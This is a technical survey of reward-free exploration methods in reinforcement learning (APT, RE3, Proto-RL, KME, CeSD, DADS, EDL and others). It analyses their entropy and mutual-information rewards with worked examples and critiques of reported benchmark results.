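The encoder keeps changing during pretraining, so the distance between two stored images changes even when the agent does nothing new. Contrastive learning also tends to spread embeddings evenly, which could raise the estimated entropy without any exploration. Liu and Abbeel tested whether the entropy reward mattered by replacing it with a constant reward for staying alive in Ms. Pac-Man. After a shortened pretraining phase, APT had visited nearly 27 times as many distinct memory states of the game. It scored 687 before any fine-tuning, compared with 364 for the constant reward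 and 307 for random play.

Finally, the reward doesn't account for how a new visit can shorten other points' nearest-neighbour distances. Take the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, with k = 1. A sixth point earns the same reward at −3.5 or 6.5, because it is 3.5 from its nearest neighbour in both places. But at 6.5 it also halves the nearest-neighbour distance of the point at 10, from 7 to 3.5. The entropy estimate is therefore lower with the new point at 6.5 (3.39 nats) than at −3.5 (3.51 nats).

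This omission should matter less in a very large sample, because the effect on existing visits is then the −1 in the entropy gradient, which is the same in every state. The reward still changes as the policy responds to it, which Liu and Abbeel describe as a challenge for reinforcement learning methods.

The APT paper also proves that the reward falls to zero once the agent has visited every state of a finite environment more than k times. The proof counts visits over all of the agent's experience, but the algorithm compares only the states in a minibatch. If the agent visits 1,000 states equally often, each state sampled in a minibatch of 512 appears on average about 0.5 more times in that minibatch. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour is therefore nearly always a different state, and the reward stays positive.

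### One name for several formulas

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark with code for eight reward-free methods, including APT. It describes APT's reward as a sum of log distances, without the power d or the constant c. The settings it lists for the code imply a different formula, log(1 + average distance to 12 neighbours).

The table shows what each formula gives when all the neighbours are equally far away. The first row is the corresponding term of the particle estimator, without its constants.

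| Formula | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle estimator, 15 dimensions | −10.40 | 0 | 10.40 |
| APT paper, 15 dimensions | 0.00003 | 0.69 | 10.40 |
| APT paper, 5 dimensions | 0.03 | 0.69 | 3.50 |
| URLB description, per neighbour | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| URLB code settings | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The APT paper's formula closely follows the estimator at large distances but is nearly flat at short distances, where the formula in the URLB settings still distinguishes between near and very near neighbours.

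The URLB embeddings have 512 dimensions, so keeping the power would have been impractical. Raising any distance above about 1.19 to the power 512 would overflow single-precision arithmetic.

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues also replaced the encoder's contrastive learning. They trained the encoder to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action, and to infer the action from two successive embeddings. From a buffer of a million transitions, they drew minibatches of 1,024 when the agent observed the state directly and 256 when it saw images. The "APT" results on the common benchmark therefore use a different reward and encoder from those in the original paper.

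### Atari games and simulated robots

For the original APT, Liu and Abbeel pretrained agents on images of three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite (a walker, a cheetah and a hopper). They then fine-tuned the agents on standard movement tasks and on new ones with sparse rewards, such as jumping above a given height or turning over from an upside-down start. APT learned faster than DrQ trained from scratch on every task, and beat DrQ pretrained with a bonus for rarely seen images. Pretraining with that bonus did not improve on training from scratch, which Liu and Abbeel attribute to the difficulty of modelling pixel-level density. Each learning curve averages only three runs.

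In the larger Atari test, agents played for 250 million steps without the game score and then had 100,000 steps, just under two hours of play, to learn with it. On a standard set of 26 games, APT's median human-normalised score was 47.5, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert human. DrQ and SPR, both trained from scratch, had medians of 26.8 and 41.5. SPR's mean was slightly higher than APT's, at 70.4 compared with 69.6. The paper's text gives APT's gain over DrQ's median as 54%, but its table implies 77%.

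These results were striking in 2021 for an agent that had never seen a game's score during pretraining. However, the comparison with DrQ and SPR leaves out the 250 million pretraining steps, 2,500 times the number used for fine-tuning.

Among reward-free methods, the closest competitor was VISR, which learns skills by maximising mutual information. The APT paper reports two different sets of VISR scores for the same 26 games: a median of 12.36 and a mean of 64.31 in one table, and a median of 9.50 and a mean of 128.07 in another. APT has the higher median in both tables, but its mean is higher than VISR's in one and much lower in the other.

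A single game can account for a difference of this size. VISR's score on Assault is 12,091.1 in one table and 1,209.1 in another, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Changing that one score moves the mean over 26 games by about 80 points, so the median is safer for comparison. Liu and Abbeel reproduced VISR themselves because its code was not available.

They also adapted DIAYN and MEPOL to images, but even with APT's contrastive encoder, the two methods reached medians of only 1.8 and 1.1. Neither was designed for images, so the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of adapting them.

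APT did best relative to VISR in games where rewards are hard to find, and worse where they are frequent. Liu and Abbeel suspect that a mismatch between the scales of the intrinsic reward and the game score slowed fine-tuning in the games with frequent rewards. The pretrained behaviour still mattered, since the score on Q*bert fell from 17,671 to 2,138 when they kept the encoder but reset the final layers of the policy and value networks.

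### Which parts of APT mattered

Liu and Abbeel changed one component at a time and repeated the test on the 26 games. The table includes DrQ trained from scratch for comparison.

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full APT | 47.5 | 69.6 |
| DrQ's original activation function | 45.7 | 67.8 |
| One gradient update per step instead of two | 41.5 | 60.1 |
| Fixed random encoder | 33.2 | 41.1 |
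| DrQ from scratch | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Random neighbours instead of nearest | 20.8 | 25.0 |

Pretraining with random neighbours in place of the nearest ones was worse than no pretraining, which is the best evidence that local distances carry useful information. The average distance to random points favours states far from the bulk of the data, even if the agent has visited them many times.

Training the encoder also helped, although a random encoder was enough to beat DrQ from scratch. Another version, without contrastive learning, reached a median of only 21.2, but it also lacked the altered copies of images, so the two results do not conflict. Each variant had three runs, compared with ten for the main result, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

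### RE3: an encoder that never learns

RE3, a method by Seo and colleagues, instead encodes each image with a convolutional network whose weights are random and never trained. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and this structure alone can make similar scenes produce similar outputs. For images of the hopper robot, the nearest neighbours under the random encoder resembled those found from the robot's true state.

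RE3's reward is log(1 + distance to the k-th neighbour), with k = 3 and the distance not raised to a power. Because the encoder never changes, RE3 can compute each embedding once and store it with the transition. It then searches the whole buffer for neighbours. If the encoder kept learning, searching the whole buffer would require re-encoding every stored image after each update.

Seo and colleagues mainly tested RE3 as a bonus added to a task reward, and in some settings they reduced its weight during training. On simulated robot tasks, the random encoder led to faster learning than encoders trained by contrastive learning or by inferring actions. It also beat a large network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. On a cheetah task with sparse rewards, the agent with RE3 reached an average score of 602, while the same algorithm without RE3 failed to solve the task. Agents pretrained on the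 RE3 reward alone also learned later tasks faster.

Seo and colleagues attribute the random encoder's advantage to stable distances. In Liu and Abbeel's Atari test, however, the learned encoder performed clearly better. The experiments differ in their images, their neighbour search and whether they include a task reward, so they do not show which encoder is better in general. Plausibly, random features are enough when a single robot moves against a plain background, and Atari screens contain more changes that have little to do with the agent's progress.

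Searching the whole buffer also has a drawback. When the agent enters a new region, a state's three nearest neighbours are likely to be states from just before and after it in the same episode. The reward then depends partly on how quickly the image changes, so moving fast can earn more than carefully exploring an equally unfamiliar place.

The RE3 module in Ray, an open-source computing framework, departs from the published method in two ways. It searches for neighbours within a batch, and it returns the neighbour's position in the batch instead of the distance to it, because it sorts indices without looking up the corresponding distances. A reward based on that position does not measure how isolated a state is.

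### K-Myriad: one entropy for many policies

APT reuses old data because collecting new data is slow. Simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor have made collection much faster. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses these simulators to return to fresh data and a direct estimate of entropy, as in MEPOL.

K-Myriad trains several policies together and maximises the entropy of the states they visit as a group. The policies share most of one network, but each has its own final layers. In every round, 1,000 simulated ants run for 600 steps, and the algorithm applies the particle estimator with k = 5 to the pooled states. A state's nearest neighbour may come from another policy, so a policy gains by visiting states the others do not. A full run of 120 million steps takes about 40 to 50 minutes.

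This objective is H(S) for the mixture of policies. As with the skill version of SMM, identical policies that each cover the whole state space would score as well as specialised ones, but in practice the policies did specialise. De Paola and colleagues estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each policy's states and those of the others, which on terrain with pyramids averaged 0.53 with 10 policies and 0.88 with 50.

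Whether more policies increased entropy depended on the terrain. On open ground, a single policy reached the highest entropy, 10 policies came close and 50 learned more slowly. With pyramids or caves, where the ants also had to climb or descend, 50 policies did best. The total amount of data was the same regardless of the number of policies, so each of the 50 policies had only 20 trajectories per update, compared with 1,000 for the single policy. Training five times as long on open ground narrowed the gap but did not close it.

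In the fine-tuning task, the ant had to come within a metre of a hidden goal. The researchers tried all 50 policies, chose the one with the highest success rate and trained it further. This policy learned faster than a single pretrained policy, though both ended at a similar level. Both clearly outperformed a policy trained from scratch within the same fine-tuning budget. This is a practical reason to keep several policies, since one may already pass near the goal.

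### SUN: measuring the whole buffer

Agents that maximise something else can also use the particle estimator as a measurement. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to set itself goals that are both rarely visited and reachable. Each candidate goal's score is its estimated reachability divided by the number of stored states near it. The agent pursues the highest-scoring candidate and picks a new one if its progress reverses.

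SUN counts the states inside a ball of fixed radius, whereas the particle estimator measures the radius needed to enclose a fixed number of states. SUN's radius has to grow with the dimension, or most balls contain only their own centre. SUN used a radius of 0.25 for most tasks and 0.5 for an eight-dimensional version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

A histogram was no more useful for measuring how evenly the agents had explored that version than it is for images. With 50 bins for each of the six continuous coordinates, there are more than 15 billion cells, and the entropy of the cell counts measures only how many cells the agent visited. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two sets of nine clusters, one tight and one wide, that occupy the same nine bins. The binned entropy is log 9 = 2.20 nats for both sets, but the particle estimate is −10.65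 nats for the tight clusters and −7.43 nats for the wide ones.

They therefore applied the particle estimator with k = 10 to the entire replay buffer, using a tree-based index to find neighbours. Two of the eight coordinates only record whether each leg touches the ground, and distances between such values mean little. The researchers therefore split the data by leg contact and action, estimated the entropy of the continuous coordinates within each group, and added the entropy of the distribution over groups. By this measure, SUN explored more evenly than random actions and two other goal-setting methods.

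This measurement avoids several of APT's approximations by using every stored state, fixed coordinates instead of a changing encoder, and the full formula, including its constants. The extra computation is practical because the result isn't needed at every training step. But like APT's reward, the measurement describes the buffer rather than the final policy.

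## 2021: Proto-RL chooses the neighbours with learned clusters

APT's reward for a state depends partly on which other states happen to be in the minibatch. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced Proto-RL to reduce this randomness. Proto-RL learns a set of cluster centres, called prototypes, and uses them to choose the states from which it measures distances.

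### When a minibatch misses a region

Suppose an agent has just discovered a small region, and its visits there make up 0.2% of the replay buffer. A random minibatch of 256 contains none of those visits with probability 0.998²⁵⁶, or about 60%. Take a state in the region that is 0.1 from its neighbours there and 1 from the nearest state outside. With k = 1, the distance that sets its reward is 1 in about 60% of minibatches and 0.1 in the rest, depending only on which states were sampled.

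Raising k causes the same problem in larger regions. With k = 3, about 60% of minibatches contain fewer than three states from a region that holds 0.9% of the buffer. Larger minibatches help, but 36% of minibatches of 512 still contain no states from the 0.2% region.

Yarats and colleagues make the same argument in words, and they expect the instability to make exploration harder to learn.

### Learning the prototypes

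The clustering comes from computer vision. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, make two altered copies of an image and assign each copy to a set of prototypes. They then train an encoder to predict one copy's assignment from the other copy. This avoids comparing every pair of images directly.

Proto-RL instead predicts the assignment of the next observation from the current one. It keeps two versions of the encoder. The online encoder learns by gradient descent, and the weights of the target encoder are a moving average of the online weights. Each update has five steps:

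1. Draw 512 transitions from the replay buffer and shift the images by a few pixels. Each observation is a stack of three successive video frames.
2. Pass the current observation through the online encoder and two further small networks, a projector and a predictor, to get a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1.
3. Take the dot product of this vector with each of 512 prototypes and divide by a temperature of 0.1. A softmax then exponentiates the results and scales them to add up to one. This gives p, the predicted probability of each prototype.
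4. Pass the next observation through the target encoder and its projector, and compute a balanced assignment q to the same prototypes.
5. Update the online networks and the prototypes to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ q log p.

The assignments are soft, so an observation can belong partly to several prototypes. Because the model is trained to predict the next observation's assignment from the current observation, states one step apart tend to get similar embeddings, which suits a distance-based reward. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the embeddings as preserving "one-step dynamical similarity".

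Yarats and colleagues stop the gradient of this loss from flowing through the target. Otherwise the networks could lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, for example by giving every observation the same assignment. They also stop the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss from reaching the encoder and the prototypes. The exploring policy therefore uses the encoder's output without changing the encoder to suit the intrinsic reward, which should make the encoder more useful for later tasks.

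### Balancing the assignments

Caron and colleagues guard against collapse differently, by making every minibatch use all the prototypes equally. Among the assignments that meet this condition, they choose the one that maximises the total similarity between observations and their prototypes, plus a small entropy term that keeps the assignments soft. The solution is the table of exponentiated similarities, with each row and each column multiplied by its own factor.

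The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds these factors by alternately rescaling the rows and columns. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) used it to compute a smoothed version of the optimal way to move probability mass from one distribution to another, several orders of magnitude faster than earlier solvers.

Suppose there are two prototypes, A and B, and two observations. Observation 1 has exponentiated similarities of 9 with A and 1 with B, and observation 2 has 4 with A and 1 with B. A softmax would assign 90% of observation 1 and 80% of observation 2 to A, leaving B almost unused. Sinkhorn-Knopp first rescales each prototype's values to add up to 1, then does the same for each observation, and repeats both steps.

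| Step | Obs. 1, A | Obs. 1, B | Obs. 2, A | Obs. 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rescale each prototype | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Rescale each observation | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| After two more rounds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both observations are more similar to A than to B, but the difference is smaller for observation 2, so most of its weight goes to B. Each prototype ends up with a total weight of one observation.

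The same is true in Proto-RL, which has as many prototypes as observations in a minibatch. It uses three rounds of rescaling, which Caron and colleagues had found sufficient. They had also found that soft assignments worked better in minibatches than assigning each observation to a single prototype.

### From prototypes to a reward

To compute the reward, Proto-RL first chooses candidate neighbours. For each prototype, it applies a softmax to the similarities between that prototype and the 512 embeddings in the minibatch, then samples one embedding from the resulting distribution. The 512 sampled embeddings enter a queue that holds 2,048, or four per prototype, and the oldest ones drop out.

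The reward is the distance from the embedding of the next observation, z′, to its third-nearest neighbour in the queue:

r = ‖z′ − NN₃(z′)‖.

The embeddings have length 1, so the reward lies between 0 and 2. The policy learns from it with soft actor-critic.

Unlike the particle estimator, this reward has no logarithm. Increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore adds as much reward as increasing it from 1.0 to 1.1, whereas with a logarithm the first increase would add 0.69 nats and the second 0.10. Omitting the logarithm does not change the ideal distribution. If the neighbours were a random sample of the agent's visits, the distance would be roughly proportional to ρ^(−1/d), where ρ is the density of visits and d is the dimension. Within a bounded region, the average of that quantity, like entropy, is highest when the visits are spread evenly.

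### What the distance now measures

The choice of candidates matters more than the missing logarithm. Yarats and colleagues say that their sampling gives more weight to novel states and less to common ones. Consider an agent that has spent 99% of its time in one room and 1% in another of the same size. If candidates are drawn at random, they are 99 times less dense in the rare room, so in two dimensions the neighbour distances there are about ten times longer, and the agent has a reason to go back. If the sampling balanced the two rooms perfectly, the distances would be about the same in both, and the agent would lose that reason.

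If the candidates are spread evenly over both rooms, the distances are the same in both, and only states outside the two rooms earn a higher reward. The reward then measures how far a state is from places the agent has already visited. It varies less between minibatches, but it no longer estimates the entropy of the visitation distribution, which depends on how often the agent visits each room.

But the balancing step works against this even spread. If every prototype has an equal share of the data, about 507 of the 512 prototypes will be in the common room and five in the rare one. Drawing one candidate per prototype then reproduces the 99-to-1 split with less randomness, and the distances still reflect how often the agent visits each room. Yarats and colleagues show prototypes spread evenly over a maze, but the agent's visits were also nearly even by then, so the prototypes could have been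 covering the maze evenly or following the agent's visits.

The published formula may not achieve either result, because the softmax that chooses candidates has no temperature. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the most similar embedding is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as the least similar one. With 512 embeddings, none has more than about a 1.4% chance of being drawn. Each prototype therefore draws its candidate from almost the whole minibatch, with only a slight preference for its own cluster.

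The queue probably accounts for much of the added stability. If the draws are nearly even, a queue filled from four minibatches has about a 7% chance of containing no embedding from the 0.2% region, compared with 36% for a single minibatch of 512. The chance would fall to about 2% if a prototype were in the region and always selected its closest embedding.

The pseudocode also has a source of noise that APT does not. It adds the new candidates to the queue before measuring distances, so a state can be its own neighbour. If the draws are nearly even, about 8% of the states in a minibatch enter the queue three or more times and get zero reward, however novel they are.

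### Half a million steps without reward, half a million with

Yarats and colleagues tested Proto-RL on camera images of simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, repeating each experiment with 10 random seeds. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps without a task reward, then 500,000 with one. In the second phase, they froze the encoder and the prototypes and started the task policy from the exploration policy. They also kept the intrinsic reward as a bonus with a weight of 0.2.

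Proto-RL outperformed APT and random exploration on all eight difficult tasks, and the curiosity method ICM on seven. It also beat DrQ on six, although DrQ trained on the task reward for the full million steps. This comparison is more demanding than those for MEPOL and the original APT because Proto-RL and DrQ had the same total number of steps.

The comparison with APT is weaker evidence because Yarats and colleagues wrote their own version of APT and froze its encoder during the task, whereas Liu and Abbeel had allowed fine-tuning. They also pretrained it for 500,000 steps, while Liu and Abbeel had used five million on simulated robots.

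One pretrained encoder could serve several tasks. Yarats and colleagues pretrained once on a walking robot and once on a robot arm, then trained on four tasks for each, such as running backwards or reaching a block in a particular corner. Proto-RL learned these tasks better than the other methods, including with 200,000 or a million pretraining steps. On the walker's running task, the other methods did worse after longer pretraining, possibly because their encoders had overfitted to the exploration data.

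The prototypes provide the targets that train the encoder and determine the candidates for the exploration reward. These roles are separable because the policy acts on the encoder's output and doesn't receive the prototype assignments. An agent could train its encoder with prototypes but measure distances to random neighbours. Yarats and colleagues did not report the task performance of such an agent, and their comparison with APT changes both the encoder training and the choice of neighbours at once.

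Even with the exploration bonus set to zero while it learned the tasks, the agent solved all of them and was competitive with the other methods, which suggests that the encoder was useful on its own. But it did worse in every experiment than with a bonus weight of 0.1 or more, especially where rewards were sparse, as in reaching for a block. Part of Proto-RL's lead therefore comes from continuing to explore during the task.

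Yarats and colleagues also measured entropy more directly, by dividing the robots' true states into cells and computing the entropy of the states in the replay buffer. This entropy was higher for Proto-RL than for the other methods, but that does not show that the final policy explored evenly. The reward also varied less with prototype-based candidates than with random ones. This supports their argument about stability, but low variance does not make an entropy estimate accurate, since a constant reward would not vary either.

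### Estimating entropy from the clusters themselves

Proto-RL uses clusters only to choose neighbours. *k-Means Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Nedergaard and Cook, 2022) estimates entropy directly from the clusters. Its method, KME, summarises the agent's history with k cluster centres (300 in the experiments) and adjusts the cluster boundaries so that each cluster holds about 1/k of the visits.

The density inside a cluster of volume m is then about 1/(km). The particle estimator uses the same idea, but with a ball instead of a cluster. Nedergaard and Cook prove that the approximation becomes exact as k grows if the density is continuous, the centres fill the space, and the boundary adjustments stay small compared with the distances between centres.

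The volume of a cluster is hard to compute in many dimensions, but it is at least the volume of the largest ball around the centre that fits inside. The radius of that ball is half of Dᵢ, the distance from centre i to the nearest other centre, corrected for the boundary adjustment. This gives an approximate lower bound, here in bits:

H(S) ≳ (d/k) Σ log₂ Dᵢ + log₂ c_d − d,

where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The bound rises as the centres move apart.

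The derivation also drops a term log₂ k because it is positive. If visits are spread evenly over a track of length 1, with k evenly spaced centres, every Dᵢ is 1/k and the bound is −log₂ k. For 300 centres that is −8.2 bits, although the true entropy is 0. Restoring the dropped term gives exactly 0. The omission does not affect training, because k is fixed, but it makes the bound a poor measure of the entropy itself.

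For each new state, KME moves the closest centre slightly towards it and uses the resulting change in the objective as the reward. In practice the objective uses the square root of Dᵢ instead of the logarithm, to avoid numerical problems when two centres are close together. Suppose there are centres at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, each new state moves its closest centre 5% of the way, and we ignore the boundary adjustments. A visit to 4 moves the last centre to 2.1 and gives a reward of 0.049. A visit to 1.2 instead moves the middle centre to 1.01, closer to the last one, and gives a reward of −0.005. APT's reward doesn't include a new state's effect on other points.

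Nedergaard and Cook tested KME as a bonus on top of a task reward, not in reward-free pretraining. Ordinary reinforcement learning found no reward on sparse-reward versions of two tasks, one with a cheetah and one with a four-legged robot. KME did better than RE3 and random network distillation on these tasks. No method made much progress with a humanoid, whose state has 67 dimensions. Nedergaard and Cook suggest applying KME to learned embeddings, which Proto-RL uses to compute neighbour distances.

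### One cluster for each skill

*Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (CeSD) learns prototypes with Sinkhorn-Knopp balancing and gives each of n skills its own cluster. A skill's reward is the distance to neighbours within that cluster only, so the skill gains nothing by being far from another skill's states. A second reward decreases as the skill visits more states in other clusters.

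The paper proves that for n clusters of equal size, the maximum entropy over all states equals the maximum entropy within one cluster plus log n. This matches the identity H(S) = H(S|Z) + I(S;Z), because the mutual information is log n when n equally likely skills never overlap. CeSD therefore encourages each skill to spread out while keeping the skills distinguishable, without a discriminator.

Each skill also has its own value function, so that learning one skill interferes less with the others. On a four-legged robot, fine-tuning worked worse when several skills shared a value function. Across 12 tasks, CeSD's typical score after fine-tuning was 91% of an expert's, compared with 75% for CIC. The method needs a finite set of skills because it cannot train a separate value function for every point in a continuous skill space.

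### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on state entropy has not generally adopted Proto-RL's way of choosing neighbours. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and De Paola and colleagues' K-Myriad both use the ordinary particle estimator. *World Model Implanting for Test-time Adaptation of Embodied Agents* (2025) does use prototypes, but to find which of several learned models of an environment suits the agent's current situation, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to make policies easier to interpret.

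*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) included Proto-RL among 20 intrinsic rewards used to train a simulated fruit fly, and compared the results with recordings of real flies. Activity in one region of a real fly's brain predicts whether it will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% from its movements alone. For DIAYN, the figures were 82.1% and 74.7%, almost the same ratio, and its skills differed in their preference for left or right turns much as individual flies do. Only DIAYN and NGU, a curiosity method, matched or exceeded the flies on both measures.

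The study provides little evidence of how well Proto-RL explores. Kutscher and colleagues trained each method only once, and the encoder and prototypes received 245 updates, compared with about 250,000 in the original pretraining. They also used minibatches of 256 with 512 prototypes, although Caron and colleagues had warned that a minibatch much smaller than the number of prototypes cannot be divided equally among them. DIAYN's discriminator had equally few updates, but it only had to distinguish 50 skills.

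## 2019 to 2021: mutual information split the other way, in DADS, EDL and APS

Three methods from 2019 to 2021, DADS, EDL and APS, are based on the state-entropy form of mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z). This form seems to offer both wide coverage and a set of skills. APT and Proto-RL explore widely, but each produces a single policy, with no skills to choose from when a task arrives, while DIAYN learns skills that tend to stay near states the agent has already visited. DADS, EDL and APS differ mainly in how they handle H(S), which no algorithm can compute exactly in a large environment.

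### What each form leaves to estimate

The skill-entropy form has only one unknown, p(z|s), and replacing it with a discriminator always gives a lower bound.

The state-entropy form has two unknown distributions, p(s|z) and p(s). If an algorithm replaces both with learned models, it computes

E[log q(s|z) − log q(s)] = I(S;Z) − E[KL(p(s|z) ‖ q(s|z))] + KL(p(s) ‖ q(s)).

Errors in the model of each skill lower the estimate, but errors in the model of states across all skills raise it. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), who introduced DADS in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, write that "the inequality goes the wrong way", meaning that the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information.

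In case A of the four-state example, two skills each stay in a different state, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two skills. If q(s|z) gives the correct state a probability of 0.9 and q(s) gives each of the four states 0.25, the estimate is log 0.9 − log 0.25 = 1.28 nats, almost twice the true value. An agent that maximises this estimate can raise it by visiting the states whose probability q(s) underestimates most.

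A particle estimate of H(S) avoids the model q(s), but it can also be too high or too low, so the guarantee is still lost.

Setting q(s) to the average of q(s|z) over skills restores a bound. Bayes' rule then turns log q(s|z) − log q(s) into log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the skill probability that the state models imply. This is DIAYN's reward with a discriminator built from state models, and it has the same upper limit of log K for K skills.

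This form has the same weakness in exploration. Campos and colleagues show that even with perfect estimates of the current policy's distributions, a state that no skill has visited gets no reward. All the densities there are zero, and adding the same tiny number to each makes the ratio of q(s|z) to the average equal to 1, so the reward is 0. Including H(S) in the objective therefore does not make the agent explore unless the estimate of H(S) rewards unfamiliar states.

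### Labels can vary while behaviour does not

Laskin and colleagues argue for the state-entropy form, saying that maximising H(Z) only makes the skill labels varied. An agent can draw its labels evenly and still do nearly the same thing for all of them, as long as a discriminator can tell the results apart. They write that the H(S) term "ensures diverse behaviors".

Their own example of four skills on a 10 × 10 grid shows that this claim is too strong. H(S) may draw the agent outwards at first, but once the skills are predictable, having each one occupy a different cell next to the starting point maximizes the mutual information in this form too.

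The number of skills matters more. Mutual information cannot exceed H(S), so K perfectly distinguishable skills guarantee a state entropy of at least log K. On this grid, four skills guarantee 1.39 of the possible 4.61 nats, 50 skills guarantee 3.91, and 100 skills require full coverage. Laskin and colleagues warn, however, that 100 skills could memorise the grid, one cell each. The choice of form therefore has no effect on the best solution when the quantities are exact. It matters because training uses approximations, and these affect the solution the agent finds.

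### DADS: skills with predictable effects

DADS, short for Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills, applies the state-entropy form to the next state, given the current one:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

From a given state, different skills should lead to different next states, while each skill's effect should be easy to predict. A network called the skill dynamics, q(s′|s,z), learns to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares its prediction for the skill in use with its average prediction for L skills drawn at random:

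r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [ (1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ) ].

Suppose there are two skills, and the average is taken over both. If the model gives the observed transition a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and 0.1 under the other, the reward is log(0.8/0.45) = 0.58 nats. If it gives 0.8 under both, the reward is 0. For continuous skills, Sharma and colleagues averaged over 500 randomly drawn skills.

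Conditioning on the current state changes which skills score well. In cases A and B, the state already identifies the skill, so the next state adds no information and I(S′;Z|S) is zero, while DIAYN's objective is at its maximum. DADS favours skills that pass through the same states and leave them in different ways. This suits walking robots, especially because the DADS policy does not observe the robot's position. From the same pose, an ant robot may head north under one skill and east under another.

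The average in the DADS reward is an approximation because it weights skills by p(z). The correct weights would be p(z|s), since some skills are more likely than others to be running in a given state. Sharma and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable for locomotion, where every skill should be usable from any state. They also tried drawing a new skill at every step, which makes the two distributions equal, but the agent learned no useful skills.

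Averaging over p(z) also changes the bound. By the Bayes' rule argument above, an exact average makes the reward a lower bound on I(S,S′;Z), the information that the two states together carry about the skill. This equals I(S;Z) + I(S′;Z|S), so the reward can exceed the intended quantity, I(S′;Z|S), by as much as I(S;Z). DADS may therefore still reward some skills that only stay in different places. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes DADS with a separately learned model of q(s′|s) instead of the average. With that version, the reward would no longer be guaranteed to be a lower bound even on I(S,S′;Z).

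### Planning with skills

After pretraining, the agent can use the skill dynamics to attempt a new task without further training. A planner simulates where different sequences of skills would lead, runs the first skill of the best sequence for a fixed number of steps, and then plans again. The planner must be able to calculate the task reward for the simulated states.

Sharma and colleagues trained DADS on the half-cheetah, the ant and a humanoid. The half-cheetah learned to run in both directions. Unlike the half-cheetah trained with DIAYN, it did not learn to flip, probably because its landings were hard to predict. The ant's paths varied much less between runs of the same skill than they did with DIAYN.

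In the main test, the ant had to walk to a given position. Planning with DADS skills brought it closer to the goal than a standard model-based method did, even when that method had trained on the test goal. The standard method learns to predict the effect of each action. Continuous skills worked better than a set of 20 discrete ones. The researchers also trained a higher-level policy to choose among the skills. It learned to reach goals with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, which supports the claim that predictable skills are easier to combine.

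For these comparisons, the researchers set up both DADS and DIAYN to distinguish skills by the ant's horizontal position. The tests therefore show that DADS finds good ways to move once a person has decided that movement matters, but they are weaker evidence of what it would find without that guidance.

DADS also learned only from fresh data, which is hard to collect on a physical robot. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced off-DADS, a version that can reuse old data, and tested it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

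### EDL: explore first, name the skills later

DADS estimates the overall state distribution from its own skills, so it can be slow to discover regions that none of them reaches. Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), the method of Campos and colleagues, separates the two problems:

1. **Explore.** Collect states that cover the environment, using any exploration method. Their distribution, p(s), stays fixed from then on.
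2. **Discover.** Train a vector-quantised autoencoder on these states. It turns each state into a vector, replaces that vector with the nearest of K learned codes, and reconstructs the state from the code. Each code becomes a skill.
3. **Learn.** Train a policy for each code z on the reward log q(s|z), where q is the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs states.

The term log p(s) drops out of the reward because the algorithm treats H(S) as a constant. Campos and colleagues model q(s|z) as a Gaussian, so its logarithm falls with the squared distance from the reconstructed state. Each skill in effect consists of going to one particular state. *Direct then Diffuse* describes a spectrum of methods, from those that treat every goal state as a separate skill to those with abstract skills. EDL with a small set of codes lies between the two.

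EDL does not necessarily end with higher mutual information than DIAYN, because ten skills that each stay in their own cell reach log 10 wherever the cells are. EDL's advantage is that its first stage determines where the cells are, so the skills can end up far apart.

Treating H(S) as constant also means that the objective is no longer a reliable bound. Suppose the exploration data cover 100 cells evenly, but each of ten skills goes to a single cell, which its model gives a probability of 0.3. The formula gives log 100 + log 0.3 = 3.40 nats, although ten skills can carry at most log 10 = 2.30 nats.

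### EDL in mazes

Campos and colleagues tested EDL in two-dimensional mazes, with ten skills and episodes of 50 steps. They compared it with a DIAYN-like method using the skill-entropy form and a DADS-like method using the state-entropy form. In a maze with narrow passages, most skills from both of these methods stayed in the first room and visited only places that an untrained policy also reached. EDL's skills spread through the whole maze.

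However, the researchers gave EDL states sampled evenly from the whole maze, which an agent in an unknown environment would not have. They did this because SMM, which learns to match a target state distribution, had failed to get through the passages when they tried it for the exploration stage. EDL did succeed with SMM in a simpler maze where the other two methods had failed.

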